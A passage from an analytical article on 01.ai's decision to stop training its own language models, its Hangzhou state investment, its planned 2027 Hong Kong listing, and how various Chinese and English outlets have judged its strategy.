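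Some local publicity described 01.ai as if it had never retreated. A second version of the 潮新闻 article called the project Hangzhou's next major headquarters for general-purpose models, after DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and described 01.ai as focused on training such models. 01.ai had stopped training its own language models at least nineteen months earlier. The same article dated the company's change of strategy to the end of 2024, before the DeepSeek moment.

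格隆汇 saw the investment as a sign that markets had begun to judge AI companies by their income as well as their models. In *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), which 金融界 republished, it conceded that the sum was not very large and pointed to Anthropic, whose revenue comes mostly from businesses. Anthropic is an awkward example because it earns that revenue with models it trains itself.

The investment gives 01.ai money and a helpful local government, but it is weak evidence of what private investors would pay for its shares. A city gains jobs, tax revenue and prestige when a well-known company moves in, and may accept a lower return in exchange. 01.ai already had bases in Wuhan and in Neijiang, a city in Sichuan, so it had worked with local governments before.

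It is also unclear how much 01.ai had raised before. 宋 describes it as having little outside capital, but 智东西 lists a round of several hundred million dollars in August 2024. The press learned of that round through leaks, and 01.ai never announced it. If the money arrived, 01.ai had more to spend on models in early 2025 than Lee's account suggests.

Lee still plans to list 01.ai in Hong Kong in 2027. According to The Standard, he said in July that the funding round before the listing would close at about the time the company published its first annual results. The Hangzhou money may therefore be only the first part of that round. 信報 reports that 01.ai would spend the proceeds of the listing on research and on the expensive infrastructure needed to run AI services. Its prospectus would have to describe its income and largest clients in much more detail than Lee has in speeches.

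### Right for 01.ai, or right in general?

Many of these judgements confuse whether 01.ai was right to stop training models with whether only a few very rich companies can justify training them. The first question depends on what else 01.ai could have done with its money and staff in early 2025, and the second depends on what happens to the companies that try.

Semafor reports Lee's general claim and says in the next sentence that his approach has paid off. But sales of Boss AI cannot show whether Moonshot will recover the cost of training Kimi K3. 01.ai could succeed or fail whether or not other developers make money from their models.

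首席人物观 makes the opposite mistake when it compares 01.ai with the Tigers that have gone public or reached enormous valuations and finds Lee's position embarrassing. Their success shows that some start-ups could keep training models, but not that 01.ai could have done so with its own finances and after several of its senior researchers had left.

01.ai was right to stop if no start-up could profit from training models, and it may still have been right if some could, because it may have been in a weaker position than they were.

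Lee has made both claims. He told 宋 in June 2026 that he had asked whether this fight suited 01.ai, and in November 2025 he told Bloomberg that start-ups in general should build on the large companies' models. The narrower claim, about 01.ai alone, is easier to defend, and the company's growth since 2024 gives it some support. But even a profit in 2027 would not prove that Lee had chosen the best course, because 01.ai could also have specialised in programming models, as Z.ai successfully did, or kept a small training team for a single industry.
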